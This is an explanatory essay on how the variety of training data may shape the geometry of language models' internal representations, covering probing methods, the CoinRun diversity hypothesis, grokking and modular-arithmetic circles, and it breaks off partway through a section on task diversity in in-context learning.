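# Why varied training data might give language models geometric internal representations

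## What the shapes are, and what counts as varied data

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. It turns each word, name or passage into a long list of numbers, called a vector or a representation. The vectors for related things often lie in simple arrangements. For example, the twelve months lie around a circle, the years of history along a curve, and cities on something like a map. Researchers call the distances, directions and overall shape of these vectors the model's representation geometry. These shapes form during training, from text alone, without anyone designing them.

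One proposed explanation for these geometric representations is variety in the training data. A network trained on a narrow range of data can fit it by memorizing it. With enough different contexts or tasks, memorizing becomes impractical, and an orderly internal layout of the world may become a more efficient way to fit all the data.

This idea involves three claims that are easy to confuse but need different kinds of evidence. The first is that a model contains information about the world, the second is that this information has a simple shape, and the third is that the variety of the training data, rather than the amount, caused that shape.

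### From text to vectors

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) examines Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. Each token has a starting vector of 2,304 numbers. The vectors then pass through 26 layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "May" gradually comes to differ between a sentence about spring and one about permission. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

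During training, the network receives a stretch of real text and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.11 when p is 0.9. The program adjusts all the network's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats the process over billions or trillions of tokens.

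Latitude and the calendar have no place of their own in this procedure. They are hidden attributes: properties of the world that shape the text but that nobody hands to the model directly. They do leave traces. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview from an interpretability company, gives the plain version for months: neighbouring months turn up in similar contexts, and a network under pressure to predict contexts efficiently ends up with similar vectors for them. (The mathematics that turns word counts into an exact circle is a later development.)

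The general word for these shapes is manifold, meaning a smooth curve or surface. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) defines a manifold through the attribute it represents. A continuous map sends each value of the attribute to its own point in vector space. If the attribute runs along an interval, as years do, the points form a curve. If it wraps around, like the time of year, they form a loop, and if it fills a rectangle, like position on a map, they form a sheet. The curve or sheet may bend through many more dimensions than the attribute has.

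### Three examples

Engels, Michaud and colleagues reported the best-known circles in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). They broke the internal vectors of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, into recurring directions, grouped directions that pointed in similar ways, and examined what each group encoded. One group encoded the months in calendar order around a circle, and another encoded the days of the week.

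Years form an open curve. Karkada and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B's vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 lie in order along a line that bends and ripples. They found much the same curve in far simpler word vectors computed from Wikipedia.

For cities, the evidence comes from decoding coordinates from the models' internal vectors, not from plotting the vectors themselves. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran 39,585 place names through Meta's Llama-2 models, saved the vector at the last token of each name, and fitted a linear function to predict latitude and longitude from that vector. On places left out of the fitting, the function explained 88 per cent of the variance in the coordinates for the smallest model and 91 per cent for the largest.

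### Probes, PCA, CKA and effective rank

Four measurements carry most of the work in this field, and each of them has blind spots.

Gurnee and Tegmark used a linear probe. The researcher freezes the model, collects vectors x for items whose attribute y is known, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w·x + b is close to y. The score, R², is computed on items left out of the fit. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score means worse than that guess. A probe can recover only the attribute the researcher chose to fit, and it doesn't show whether the model uses that attribute.

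A subtler problem is that the probe may supply the geometry itself. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this possibility about their own result. If the model had only a separate yes-or-no direction for each country, a probe could multiply each direction by the country's coordinates and add up the results. This would put every city at the centre of its country, but the map would be in the probe. They tested for this by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training data. For each place, their error measure is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own prediction is, so 0.5 is chance. Leaving out countries raised the error for the smallest Llama-2 from 0.071 to 0.170. The probes tended to put the missing countries in the right relative direction but the wrong absolute position.

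*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reports that guessing the average position of a place's true country already gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, so a high score mostly reflects getting the country right. Within countries, predictions from the smallest Llama-2 correlated with true latitude at only 0.35 and with longitude at 0.23. Static word vectors, which assign each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it in text, reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 without a language model. When Barenholtz left out entire continents, every representation did worse than guessing the mean. However, after Barenholtz removed everything that a country label could predict, a new probe still ordered places within countries, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. The representations clearly contain geographic information, including some finer layout within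 countries, but the probe scores don't establish that the model contains a world map.

Principal component analysis (PCA) doesn't require choosing an attribute in advance. It finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. Most of the pictures in this literature plot the top two of these components. Bau (2024) explains to students in *Geometry of Distributed Representations* that PCA keeps the most important directions and drops the rest. "Important" here means only that the variation is large, so the top two components may not show a shape clearly. For example, Engels and colleagues usually saw their circles, including the month circle in GPT-2, best in the second and third components, because the first tracked a kind of overall intensity. For US states in Gemma 2 2B, Karkada and colleagues set aside the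 top component because it mainly separated names like "New York", which take two tokens, from names that take one.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two networks. Run the same n inputs through both, stack the first network's vectors as the rows of a matrix X and the second's as the rows of Y, and subtract the mean from every column. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It measures whether inputs that lie close together in one network also lie close together in the other, and rotating or uniformly enlarging either set of vectors leaves it unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues brought it to neural networks in 2019. As *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recounts, it could match corresponding layers of networks that differed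 only in their random seed, where several older measures failed.

CKA scores can be too low or too high. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise lowers the score even when two representations are otherwise identical, and according to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), duplicated or unevenly scaled features can also lower it. Using too few inputs raises the score, which is why *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a corrected version. Even an accurate high score doesn't show what structure the two networks share, and their representations could be tangled in the same way.

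Effective rank measures how many directions a set of vectors effectively occupies. Dividing the variance along each principal component by the total variance gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and the effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). If k directions have equal shares and the others have none, the effective rank is exactly k. Some papers use a similar measure, the participation ratio, which is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of their squares. Neither measure describes a shape. A circle and a filled disc both score 2, and a curve of years, which has one underlying dimension, scores well above 1 if it bends a lot. A low value also doesn't prove that a network has learned anything. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) reports that untrained vision networks had participation ratios of at most 3.8 on some standard image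 sets, compared with 8.7 to 16.6 for trained ones.

### Four towns on a square

Four towns at the corners of a square can illustrate the difference between "readable" and "well laid out". The variable a is +1 for the two eastern towns and −1 for the two western ones, and b is +1 for the two northern towns and −1 for the two southern ones.

One network gives each town the vector (a, b, 0). The four vectors form a flat square, which is an accurate map of the towns. Another network gives each town (a, b, ab), so the third number is +1 for the north-east and south-west towns and −1 for the other two. That lifts one diagonal of the square and lowers the other, so the four vectors form the corners of a regular tetrahedron.

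| | Flat square | Tetrahedron |
|---|---|---|
| R² of probes for east–west and north–south | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Distance between towns that share a side | 2 | 2.83 |
| Distance between towns on a diagonal | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Effective rank | 2 | 3 |
| CKA with the flat square | 1 | 0.82 |

The probes work perfectly in both cases because each one uses only the first or the second number. But in the tetrahedron every town is equally far from every other, so you can't tell from the distances which towns are neighbours. A lookup table with a separate entry for each town would have the same layout.

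The difference matters when we fit the east–west probe on only three towns and use it to predict the value for the south-western one. On the flat square, the three towns determine the prediction, which is −1, the correct value. On the tetrahedron, many probes fit the three towns equally well, and the one with the smallest weights gives +⅓, which puts a western town slightly in the east.

Stretching the third number to ±2 distorts the map further, making towns on a diagonal the nearest pairs (2.83 apart, against 4.47 for true neighbours). The probes remain perfect, and the participation ratio returns to exactly 2, its value for the faithful map.

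Kutluozen and colleagues found the same contrast in a simulation with two hidden attributes. Probing worked almost perfectly on an untrained network with random weights once it was about 100 units wide, because a probe can combine enough random units to approximate nearly any smooth function. To address this, they run the probe backwards and measure how much of the variation in the vectors the attributes account for. In a network trained to report the attributes, with a penalty on large weights, this reverse R² was 0.99 and the points lay on a flat plane. In the random network it was about 0.2 and the points lay on a saddle. One limit of the reverse test is that it also gives a low score to an attribute laid out neatly along a curve, as years are.

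### What "rich" can mean

Papers on this subject often describe one model's geometry as richer or better than another's, which could mean at least four measurable things.

- **More attributes are readable.** Modell, for example, let the probe search for whatever functions of a release date it could predict from Llama-2's vectors for songs, films and books, and recovered a set of features that roughly separate the decades, in addition to the year itself.
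- **Attributes are readable that the training never called for.** A researcher might train a network only on distances between towns and then probe for compass position. This is a clean test in small experiments. It is much harder to apply to a language model, because almost any attribute helps to predict some token somewhere.
- **The layout is smoother.** Things that are close in the world have vectors that are close, and points in between stand for values in between.
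- **Separately trained models agree more closely,** usually as measured by CKA.

A shape can be richer by one of these measures and poorer by another. The tetrahedron has more readable attributes than the flat square, since a probe can also tell which diagonal a town is on, but it is clearly less smooth. Kutluozen and colleagues found something similar in one family of trained image models. From the smallest model to the largest, the attributes became more readable (the ordinary probe score rose from 0.855 to 0.914) but took up less of the models' geometry (the reverse score fell from 0.257 to 0.169).

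Smoothness is the easiest of the four to assume from a picture. Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral 7B, another open model, "very early on Monday" lands slightly towards Sunday, which suggests that the circle of weekdays is continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and two other models in *Spokes, not a Ring*. When they moved an early-layer vector steadily around the ring, the model's output barely changed near each day, then changed quickly in the gap before the next. Clock times shifted the vectors in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shifted them by similar amounts. They conclude that the weekdays are seven separate states arranged in a circle. That seems right for weekdays, which are seven separate words, but it may not hold for years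 or places, whose values are much more finely spaced.

### Four kinds of variety, and why quantity is different

"Varied data" is just as loose a phrase. Take a body of text about cities. It could be varied in any of these ways:

- **Contexts per fact.** The position of Lyon might appear once, in a gazetteer, or it might lie behind train timetables, weather reports and wine lists.
- **Tasks about one world.** The text might pose only one sort of question, such as the distance between two cities, or it might also ask for compass directions and travel times. All the answers depend on the same hidden map.
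- **Coverage of possible situations.** The distances might involve a few pairs of cities or nearly every pair. For a board game, the equivalent is how many of the possible positions the recorded games reach.
- **Mix of sources or languages.** The text might come from one encyclopedia, or from books, forums, code and newspapers in forty languages.

A corpus can have a lot of one kind of variety and little of another. A corpus in forty languages may repeat the same thousand facts in each, while a single repetitive table can cover every pair of cities. A result about the number of tasks therefore may not apply to the mix of languages.

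All four also have to be separated from the quantity of data, but outside the laboratory they rarely are, because a larger corpus normally contains more of everything. Gurnee and Tegmark found that Llama-2 gave much more accurate coordinates than Pythia, an older family of open models, and suspected the reason was the size of the training corpus, 2 trillion tokens against 300 billion. They may well be right, but the two families also learned from different collections of text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more text from the effect of more varied text.

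Barenholtz's figures weakly suggest that the amount of text is not all that matters. One set of static word vectors was trained on about 100 billion tokens of news, and another on 6 billion tokens of Wikipedia and newswire. The news vectors did somewhat better at predicting the coordinates of places, but worse at predicting the year in which historical figures died (an R² of 0.42 against 0.50), despite being trained on roughly seventeen times as much text. Wikipedia's many biographies may be the reason, but the two sets also came from different algorithms, which could explain the difference instead.

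More text of the same sort will produce the shapes if quantity is the cause, but it may not if variety is. The direct test is to hold the number of training tokens fixed and change only how varied they are, for example by comparing a thousand sentences shown a thousand times each with a million different sentences shown once. But with the total fixed, each added context or task leaves less training on the others, so varied data that fails to produce a better layout may have failed only because the network had too little training on each part.

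## 2020: The diversity hypothesis, from a video-game agent

An early version of the idea that variety produces orderly representations came from research on a video-game agent. In 2020 Jacob Hilton, Nick Cammarata and three colleagues analyzed a network that had learned to play CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs and jumps past saws, lava and moving enemies to reach a coin. The game generates every level at random, so a player keeps meeting new arrangements of the same few objects. Hilton and his colleagues suspected that this randomness made the network understandable.

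### How they read the network

The network learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success) over about 2 billion time steps. At each step it receives a single 64 by 64 pixel picture and has no memory of earlier ones. It outputs a probability for each of nine possible actions and a number called the value, which estimates the reward still to come. The only reward is for reaching the coin, so the value is roughly the probability of finishing the level, reduced by 0.1 per cent for each step needed to get there. For example, if the character is certain to reach the coin in 100 steps, the value is about 0.90.

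Each picture passes through five convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across the picture and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. Hilton and colleagues concentrated on the third layer, which has 32 filters. If A stands for all the numbers in that layer and F for the rest of the network, the value is F(A). They divided it up among the entries of A with the formula

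attribution = A ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA) dα,

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The formula scales the layer up from zero to its actual size and adds up how sensitive the value is to each entry along the way. The results sum to F(A) − F(0), so they account for the whole difference between the value and its baseline. A coin on the screen usually contributes a positive amount and a saw a negative one.

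They then collected attributions from a few thousand pictures and looked for a small number of recurring patterns across the filters. Each pattern is a direction in the layer's vector space, which they called a "feature." To find out what a feature detected, they looked at the patches of game screen that activated it most strongly. One feature responded to saws, another to coins, and another to enemies moving left.

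To test whether the network used these features, Hilton and colleagues changed its weights so that the next layer no longer received anything along the saw direction. Over 10,000 levels, the share that ended in a collision with a saw rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while failures from other causes stayed about the same, so the network clearly did use that direction. When they instead left the network alone and made the saws invisible in the game, the share reached 32.2 per cent. The network must therefore have had other ways of detecting saws that the analysis had missed.

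### The hypothesis

Nearly all the features the researchers could interpret were in the third layer. Those features located objects, and CoinRun randomizes how objects are arranged. It varies much less in its fine detail and overall rules. It has only a handful of visual patterns, and the earlier layers seemed mostly to contain memorized colour combinations for detecting them. Its dynamics follow a few simple rules, and the later layers seemed to contain mixtures of object combinations that the researchers found hard to decipher. They found no interpretable features unless the network had trained on many random levels.

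The diversity hypothesis, proposed as an explanation, is that interpretable features tend to arise at a given level of abstraction (such as colour patches, objects or whole situations) if and only if the training data is varied enough at that level.

The match between the readable layer and the randomized part of the game is suggestive, but it partly reflects how the researchers built the network. They had simplified a standard design to make it easier to interpret, and using five convolutional layers instead of twelve seemed to matter most. With twelve, the object features were spread over several layers and mixed with less readable features.

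The "only if" half of the hypothesis is based on the idea that interpretable features must be fairly general, meaning that they respond to the same thing wherever it appears. Training on only a few situations doesn't push a network to develop general features, because the network can do just as well by memorizing those situations.

Hilton and colleagues didn't expect the "if" half of the hypothesis to hold strictly, because a feature must also be relevant to the task. If detecting background scenery doesn't help with the task, a network won't develop a scenery detector, however varied the scenery is. But they expected variety to be sufficient very often in practice, since they thought a lack of variety is usually what stops a network from generalizing.

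### From 100 levels to 100,000

To test the hypothesis, they made seven training sets, ranging from 100 levels to 100,000, and trained two networks on each. They tested each network on 10,000 levels drawn from its training set and 10,000 drawn from the full range of possible levels. Two researchers then independently scored eight features in each network, without knowing how many levels it had trained on. They checked whether each feature consistently focused on the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense.

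In the table, A and B are the two networks trained on each number of levels. All figures are rounded percentages.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed (A, B) | Interpretable, scorer 1 (A, B) | Interpretable, scorer 2 (A, B) | Mean of the four scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62, 64 | 53, 15 | 9, 4 | 20 |
| 300 | 67, 68 | 23, 14 | 9, 6 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 75, 73 | 11, 15 | 10, 21 | 14 |
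| 3,000 | 90, 90 | 45, 24 | 26, 45 | 35 |
| 10,000 | 98, 97 | 90, 54 | 56, 73 | 68 |
| 30,000 | 99, 99 | 75, 90 | 90, 84 | 85 |
| 100,000 | 99, 99 | 91, 96 | 70, 78 | 84 |

Every network completed more than 99 per cent of the levels it had trained on, but a network trained on 100 levels failed more than a third of the time on new ones. A network trained on 100,000 levels did almost as well on new levels as on its training levels.

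The features of a network trained on 100 levels suggest how it managed this. Its value estimate rose smoothly as the character moved through a level, as if the network had memorized how many steps were left, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. After many passes through the same 100 levels, the network can use these objects to identify the level and how far along it is. It can then estimate the value without detecting saws or enemies, though this method fails on levels it hasn't seen.

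This experiment comes closer to separating variety from quantity than most comparisons between language models do. An agent can replay the same hundred levels any number of times, so researchers can vary the number of levels without changing the amount of practice. The number of levels is most like one kind of variety in text, the coverage of possible situations.

### How far to trust the scores

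The overall trend is large, but the individual scores are noisy. The clearest example is the first scorer's series for network A, which falls from 53 per cent with 100 levels to 11 per cent with 1,000, then climbs to 90 per cent with 10,000. The second scorer rated the same eight features of the 100-level network at only 9 per cent, 44 percentage points lower than the first. Both of the second scorer's series also fall by smaller amounts between 30,000 and 100,000 levels. Hilton and colleagues described the scoring as subjective and noisy, and suggested that this may be unavoidable.

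The researchers also acknowledged two flaws in the procedure. The scorers weren't completely blind, because they could see graphs of the value, and a smoothly rising value is a sign that a network trained on few levels. And because the work was tedious, the researchers stopped once they thought the trend was clear, which introduces some selection bias. They called the results primarily illustrative.

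The scoring rule has another problem. A feature lost marks if it treated background objects as relevant, but relying on the background is also one of the main reasons a network would fail on new levels. The interpretability scores and the results on unseen levels were therefore bound to rise together to some extent, even without a deeper connection between them. This affects the claim that variety produces interpretable features *by way of* generalization more than the simpler finding that more levels led to features people could understand.

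The two measures also don't rise together. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, completion of unseen levels rose from about 63 to 74 per cent, while the mean interpretability score fell from 20 to 14. Between 1,000 and 10,000 levels, the mean score rose to 68. If the single score of 53 per cent is an error, the mean was roughly flat over the first tenfold increase instead of falling, but either way nearly all the improvement in interpretability came with the second.

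### Variety that the network can ignore

Hilton and colleagues qualified their hypothesis because a technique called feature visualization mostly failed on the CoinRun network. The technique starts from an image of random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to make a chosen neuron respond more strongly. It produces recognizable patterns in a network trained on ImageNet, a broad collection of photographs, but it produced only featureless clouds of colour beyond the first layer of the CoinRun network.

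Under the diversity hypothesis, the likely cause was the game's small stock of images, so the researchers added more variety. They retrained the network on a version of the game with randomly generated drawings for its characters and objects. They also added noise to the images, both pixel by pixel and in larger patches, and briefly tried adversarial training, which exposes a network to images altered to mislead it. None of this noticeably improved the visualizations.

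Their explanation is that CoinRun doesn't require much visual ability. Even with the new drawings, a network can manage with shortcuts such as looking for a particular small arrangement of pixels. These shortcuts work on the pictures the game produces but behave unpredictably on the much larger range of pictures that feature visualization searches.

They drew two refinements from this. One concerns the phrase "at that level of abstraction". A lack of variety in the fine visual detail seemed to spoil the visualizations at every level, including the level of objects, where the game is varied. This could be a fault of the technique, which has to work backwards through the early layers to reach the pixels, but the levels may not be as independent as the hypothesis implies.

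The other refinement is that variety has to be judged against what the task requires. New drawings make the data more varied by any simple count, but they don't push the network to learn something different if the old kind of shortcut still works. This refinement seems to me the more useful of the two for language models. Adding documents, topics or languages to a training corpus may have no effect on a representation if the model can predict the added text without that representation.

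### From readable features to shapes

The CoinRun study is evidence about readable features in an image network, which is only indirectly relevant to a circle of months in a language model. Hilton and colleagues asked whether a direction picked out one kind of object. They didn't measure how the vectors for related things lay relative to one another, so the study has no equivalent of neighbouring months or distances between cities. A network could have a clear direction for saws and another for coins without any interesting geometry between them. The proposed mechanism, in which a network learns something more general once memorizing stops working, does carry over.

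Hilton and colleagues considered the hypothesis highly unproven. They asked whether it would hold outside reinforcement learning, whether large enough networks might develop interpretable features even without variety, and whether anyone could predict how much variety is enough. Starting in 2022, other researchers studied a version of the last question by looking for the number of examples or tasks at which a network stops memorizing.

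In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that networks are far easier to read than most researchers believe. From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimated that roughly 90 per cent of its "neuron poles" have one main job. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that this defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

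The essay's main explanation has little to do with training variety. In a list of reasons why a neuron might look unreadable, quoted by the blogger thezvi, Cammarata mentions poor training data only in passing, alongside poor architecture, as a possible cause of bad learning. In his main example, researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. After improvements to the architecture, with the same training data and model size, Cammarata found 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret, though better tools may account for part of the difference. The original training data was evidently varied enough to support readable features in that layer, but the network's architecture hindered them.

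## 2022 to 2026: How many examples or tasks it takes to stop memorising

A network needs more capacity to store each additional example, but a rule that covers all of them takes the same capacity however many there are. If training favours the solution that uses less capacity, then past some number of different examples a network should switch from storing examples to using the rule. This is the simplest way variety could change what a network learns, and it fits the results for the CoinRun agents, which needed thousands of levels before they performed well on new ones. Most of the detailed evidence comes from arithmetic, where researchers know the rule and can count every possible example.

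### Grokking

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. More generally, the sum of a and b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on part of the table for operations like this one and tested them on the rest. Each number was a separate symbol with no internal structure, so nothing in the symbols showed that 5 comes after 4. In their best-known run, the network trained on half the table for division modulo 97 and answered almost all its training examples correctly within 1,000 steps. It took nearly a million steps to do as well on the other half, with very little improvement before step 100,000. Power and colleagues called this delayed jump "grokking".

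The delay depends heavily on the number of examples. For a table of permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30 per cent of the table in the training set, each cut of 1 per cent lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 per cent. The delay disappears with plenty of examples. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) reports that in modular addition the time to generalize fell from 3,500 steps to 500, about as long as it takes to learn the training set.

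As with the CoinRun levels, a larger training set here means wider coverage of the possible situations, not more training. Wider coverage isn't always enough, since Power and colleagues' networks never generalised on the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

### Five circles for one sum

When Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of networks that had learned modular addition, some of the plots showed the numbers arranged in a circle. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what the circle does. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. It represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. In other words, it places the numbers around a circle, with each step covering k/113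 of a turn. Later parts of the network combine these values using two school identities:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

This amounts to adding the two angles. On the 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Their sum is 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, the position of 2. The network then gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)), which is largest when c is correct.

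One circle would barely distinguish the right answer from the next number up. With k = 1, they would score 1 and 0.998. The network used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

Nanda and colleagues checked that the network used these circles by removing parts of its output, which gives stronger evidence than a probe can. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network's predictions much worse, and removing everything except the five made them slightly better.

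The months lie in calendar order on their circle, but the numbers on these circles need not lie in counting order. On the circle with k = 14, the number 1 is an eighth of a turn from 0, but 8 is only 3 degrees away, because eight steps make almost exactly one full turn. Modular addition works the same way with any of the step sizes the network uses, so the task doesn't require 1 to be closer to 0 than 8 is. The rule for addition therefore doesn't by itself explain why the months are in order.

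The circles also formed gradually, starting well before the network did well on unseen sums. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies at successive points in training and measured how much worse the network did on its training examples. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network hardly relied on the frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes it relied on them more and more, but it still did poorly on unseen sums. Its performance on those sums jumped only afterwards, as training removed what remained of the memorized solution. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports a more extreme case in another kind of network. Models that got only 0.40 per cent of sums right already contained enough of the pattern that an idealized model built from it got 95.8 per cent right.

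### How sums force a regular layout

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) explained in *Towards Understanding Grokking* why enough examples should produce an orderly layout. They studied a simplified network that gives each number a vector. To add two numbers, the network adds their vectors and passes the result to a decoder, a small network that outputs the answer. They began with ordinary addition, where sums don't wrap around as they do on a clock.

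Suppose the training set contains 0 + 4 and 1 + 3. Both must give 4. If the decoder gives different answers for different points, the two pairs must add up to the same point, so E₀ + E₄ = E₁ + E₃, where E₀ is the vector for 0 and so on. In general, whenever a + b = c + d and both sums are in the training set,

Eₐ + E_b = E_c + E_d.

The four vectors then form a parallelogram, and the step from 0 to 1 is the same as the step from 3 to 4.

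Take the numbers 0 to 5, which have 21 different sums if order doesn't matter. In Liu and colleagues' example the network trains on only these seven:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | | | 2 | | 4 | |
| **1** | | 2 | | 4 | | 6 |
| **2** | | | | | 6 | |
| **3** | | | | 6 | | |

Since 0 + 2 = 1 + 1, the vector for 1 lies halfway between those for 0 and 2, so the steps from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 are the same vector, s. Since 0 + 4 = 1 + 3, the step from 3 to 4 is also s. Since 2 + 4 = 3 + 3, the vector for 3 lies halfway between those for 2 and 4, so the step from 2 to 3 is s too. Since 1 + 5 = 2 + 4, the step from 4 to 5 is also s. All six numbers therefore lie on a straight line at equal intervals, although nobody gave the network their order.

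The line lets the network answer sums it has never seen. If it learns that 0 + 5 = 5, it also gets 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 right, because those pairs add up to the same point. A network that stored each sum separately would have to learn all three.

These seven sums were well chosen, and a random selection usually has to be larger. For the numbers 0 to 9, Liu and colleagues calculated that a random training set becomes likely to determine every number's position on the line at about 40 per cent of the table, or 22 of the 55 sums. A smaller set usually leaves some positions undetermined. When they trained networks, the time needed to form a regular layout also changed sharply at around 40 per cent. Repeating the same sums would not have helped, since a repeated sum adds no new equation. In the early work, this is the most direct link between the variety of the training data and the shape of the representation.

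The result depends on how Liu and colleagues built their network, which had to add the two vectors. In the tests of the theory, each vector was a single number. They point out that in a larger space, the numbers could lie on a line in one dimension and be scattered in all the others, as long as the decoder ignored those others. The equations would hold in the dimension the decoder uses, but the overall layout could still be disordered, much like the four towns on a tetrahedron.

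The argument also doesn't apply exactly to clocks. On a six-hour clock, 0 + 0 and 3 + 3 both give 0, so the equation would put 0 and 3 at the same point. A circle still works because the decoder can give the same answer for many points. When a network adds two vectors on a circle, the result lies on the line through the centre at the average of their angles. Pairs with the same total give results on the same line but at different distances from the centre, so the decoder has to learn to ignore the distance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory would need a different notion of distance to cover this case.

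In a transformer trained on addition modulo 53, the circle appeared in the top two principal components just as the network began to answer unseen sums perfectly. The effective rank of the vectors rose until that point and then fell steeply.

### Measuring the cost of memorizing

In Liu and colleagues' account, examples matter because they pin down the layout. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed the storage-cost explanation instead. They measure cost by the parameter norm, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared parameters. Many training programs include weight decay, a penalty on this norm, so that the network minimizes

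prediction penalty + (α/2) · ‖θ‖²,

where θ stands for all the parameters and α sets the strength of the decay. Confident predictions need large outputs, and large outputs usually need large parameters. If two solutions both get every training example right, training will gradually shift towards the one that can be equally confident with smaller parameters.

Varma and colleagues compared the weight norm a network needs to memorise sums with the norm it needs to apply the rule. For pure memorising, they trained networks on sums with random answers, which no rule can fit. For the rule, they used networks trained on so many examples that almost all of their output came from the circles. At the same level of confidence, memorising needed a larger norm as the training set grew, while the rule needed the same norm at every size. The results varied a lot between random starting points, but the difference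 between the two trends was clear.

Memorising and using the rule should therefore incur equal weight-decay penalties at some critical number of examples. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already learned the rule would lose it if training continued on fewer examples than this. They trained networks on the whole table for addition modulo 113 until the networks made no errors, then continued on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the remaining sums fell to nearly zero. As predicted, this size was the same whatever the strength of the weight decay, because changing the strength affects both penalties in the same way. The networks lost the rule because their training had become less varied, even though they had trained for longer in total.

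They also trained 200 networks from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 examples (12 to 16 per cent of the table), a range they judged to be just above the critical size. At least six had middling accuracy on unseen sums, apparently using a mixture of the two solutions.

This explanation relies on weight decay, but Power and colleagues saw grokking without any. Varma and colleagues suspect that training without weight decay also favours efficient solutions, but they didn't show this. They also expect the sharp switch to be special to tasks like modular addition, which have one efficient rule, one inefficient way of memorising, and nothing in between. Predicting text involves spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, with solutions at many levels of efficiency, so a language model may have no single point at which it stops memorising.

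### From examples to tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues varied the number of tasks instead of the number of examples. They studied in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters.

Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The prompt contained up to 16 pairs (x, y), where x was a random vector and y was w·x plus noise with variance σ² = 0.25. The transformer had to predict each y from the pairs before it. For each training run, the researchers drew M tasks at random and used only those, but the inputs and noise were always new. In the main comparison, every model trained on 128 million sequences, so changing M changed the variety of the data but not the quantity.

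There are two ideal ways to make these predictions. A memorizing predictor knows the M training tasks and estimates w as a weighted average of them:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²).

The better a stored task fits the pairs in the prompt, the more weight it gets. No other method does better on the training tasks. The alternative is ridge regression, which ignores the list of tasks and fits w directly to the prompt, with a slight pull towards zero:

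ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

Here the rows of X are the inputs seen so far, y lists their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression is the best method if w can be any list of numbers drawn from the bell curve that produced the training tasks.

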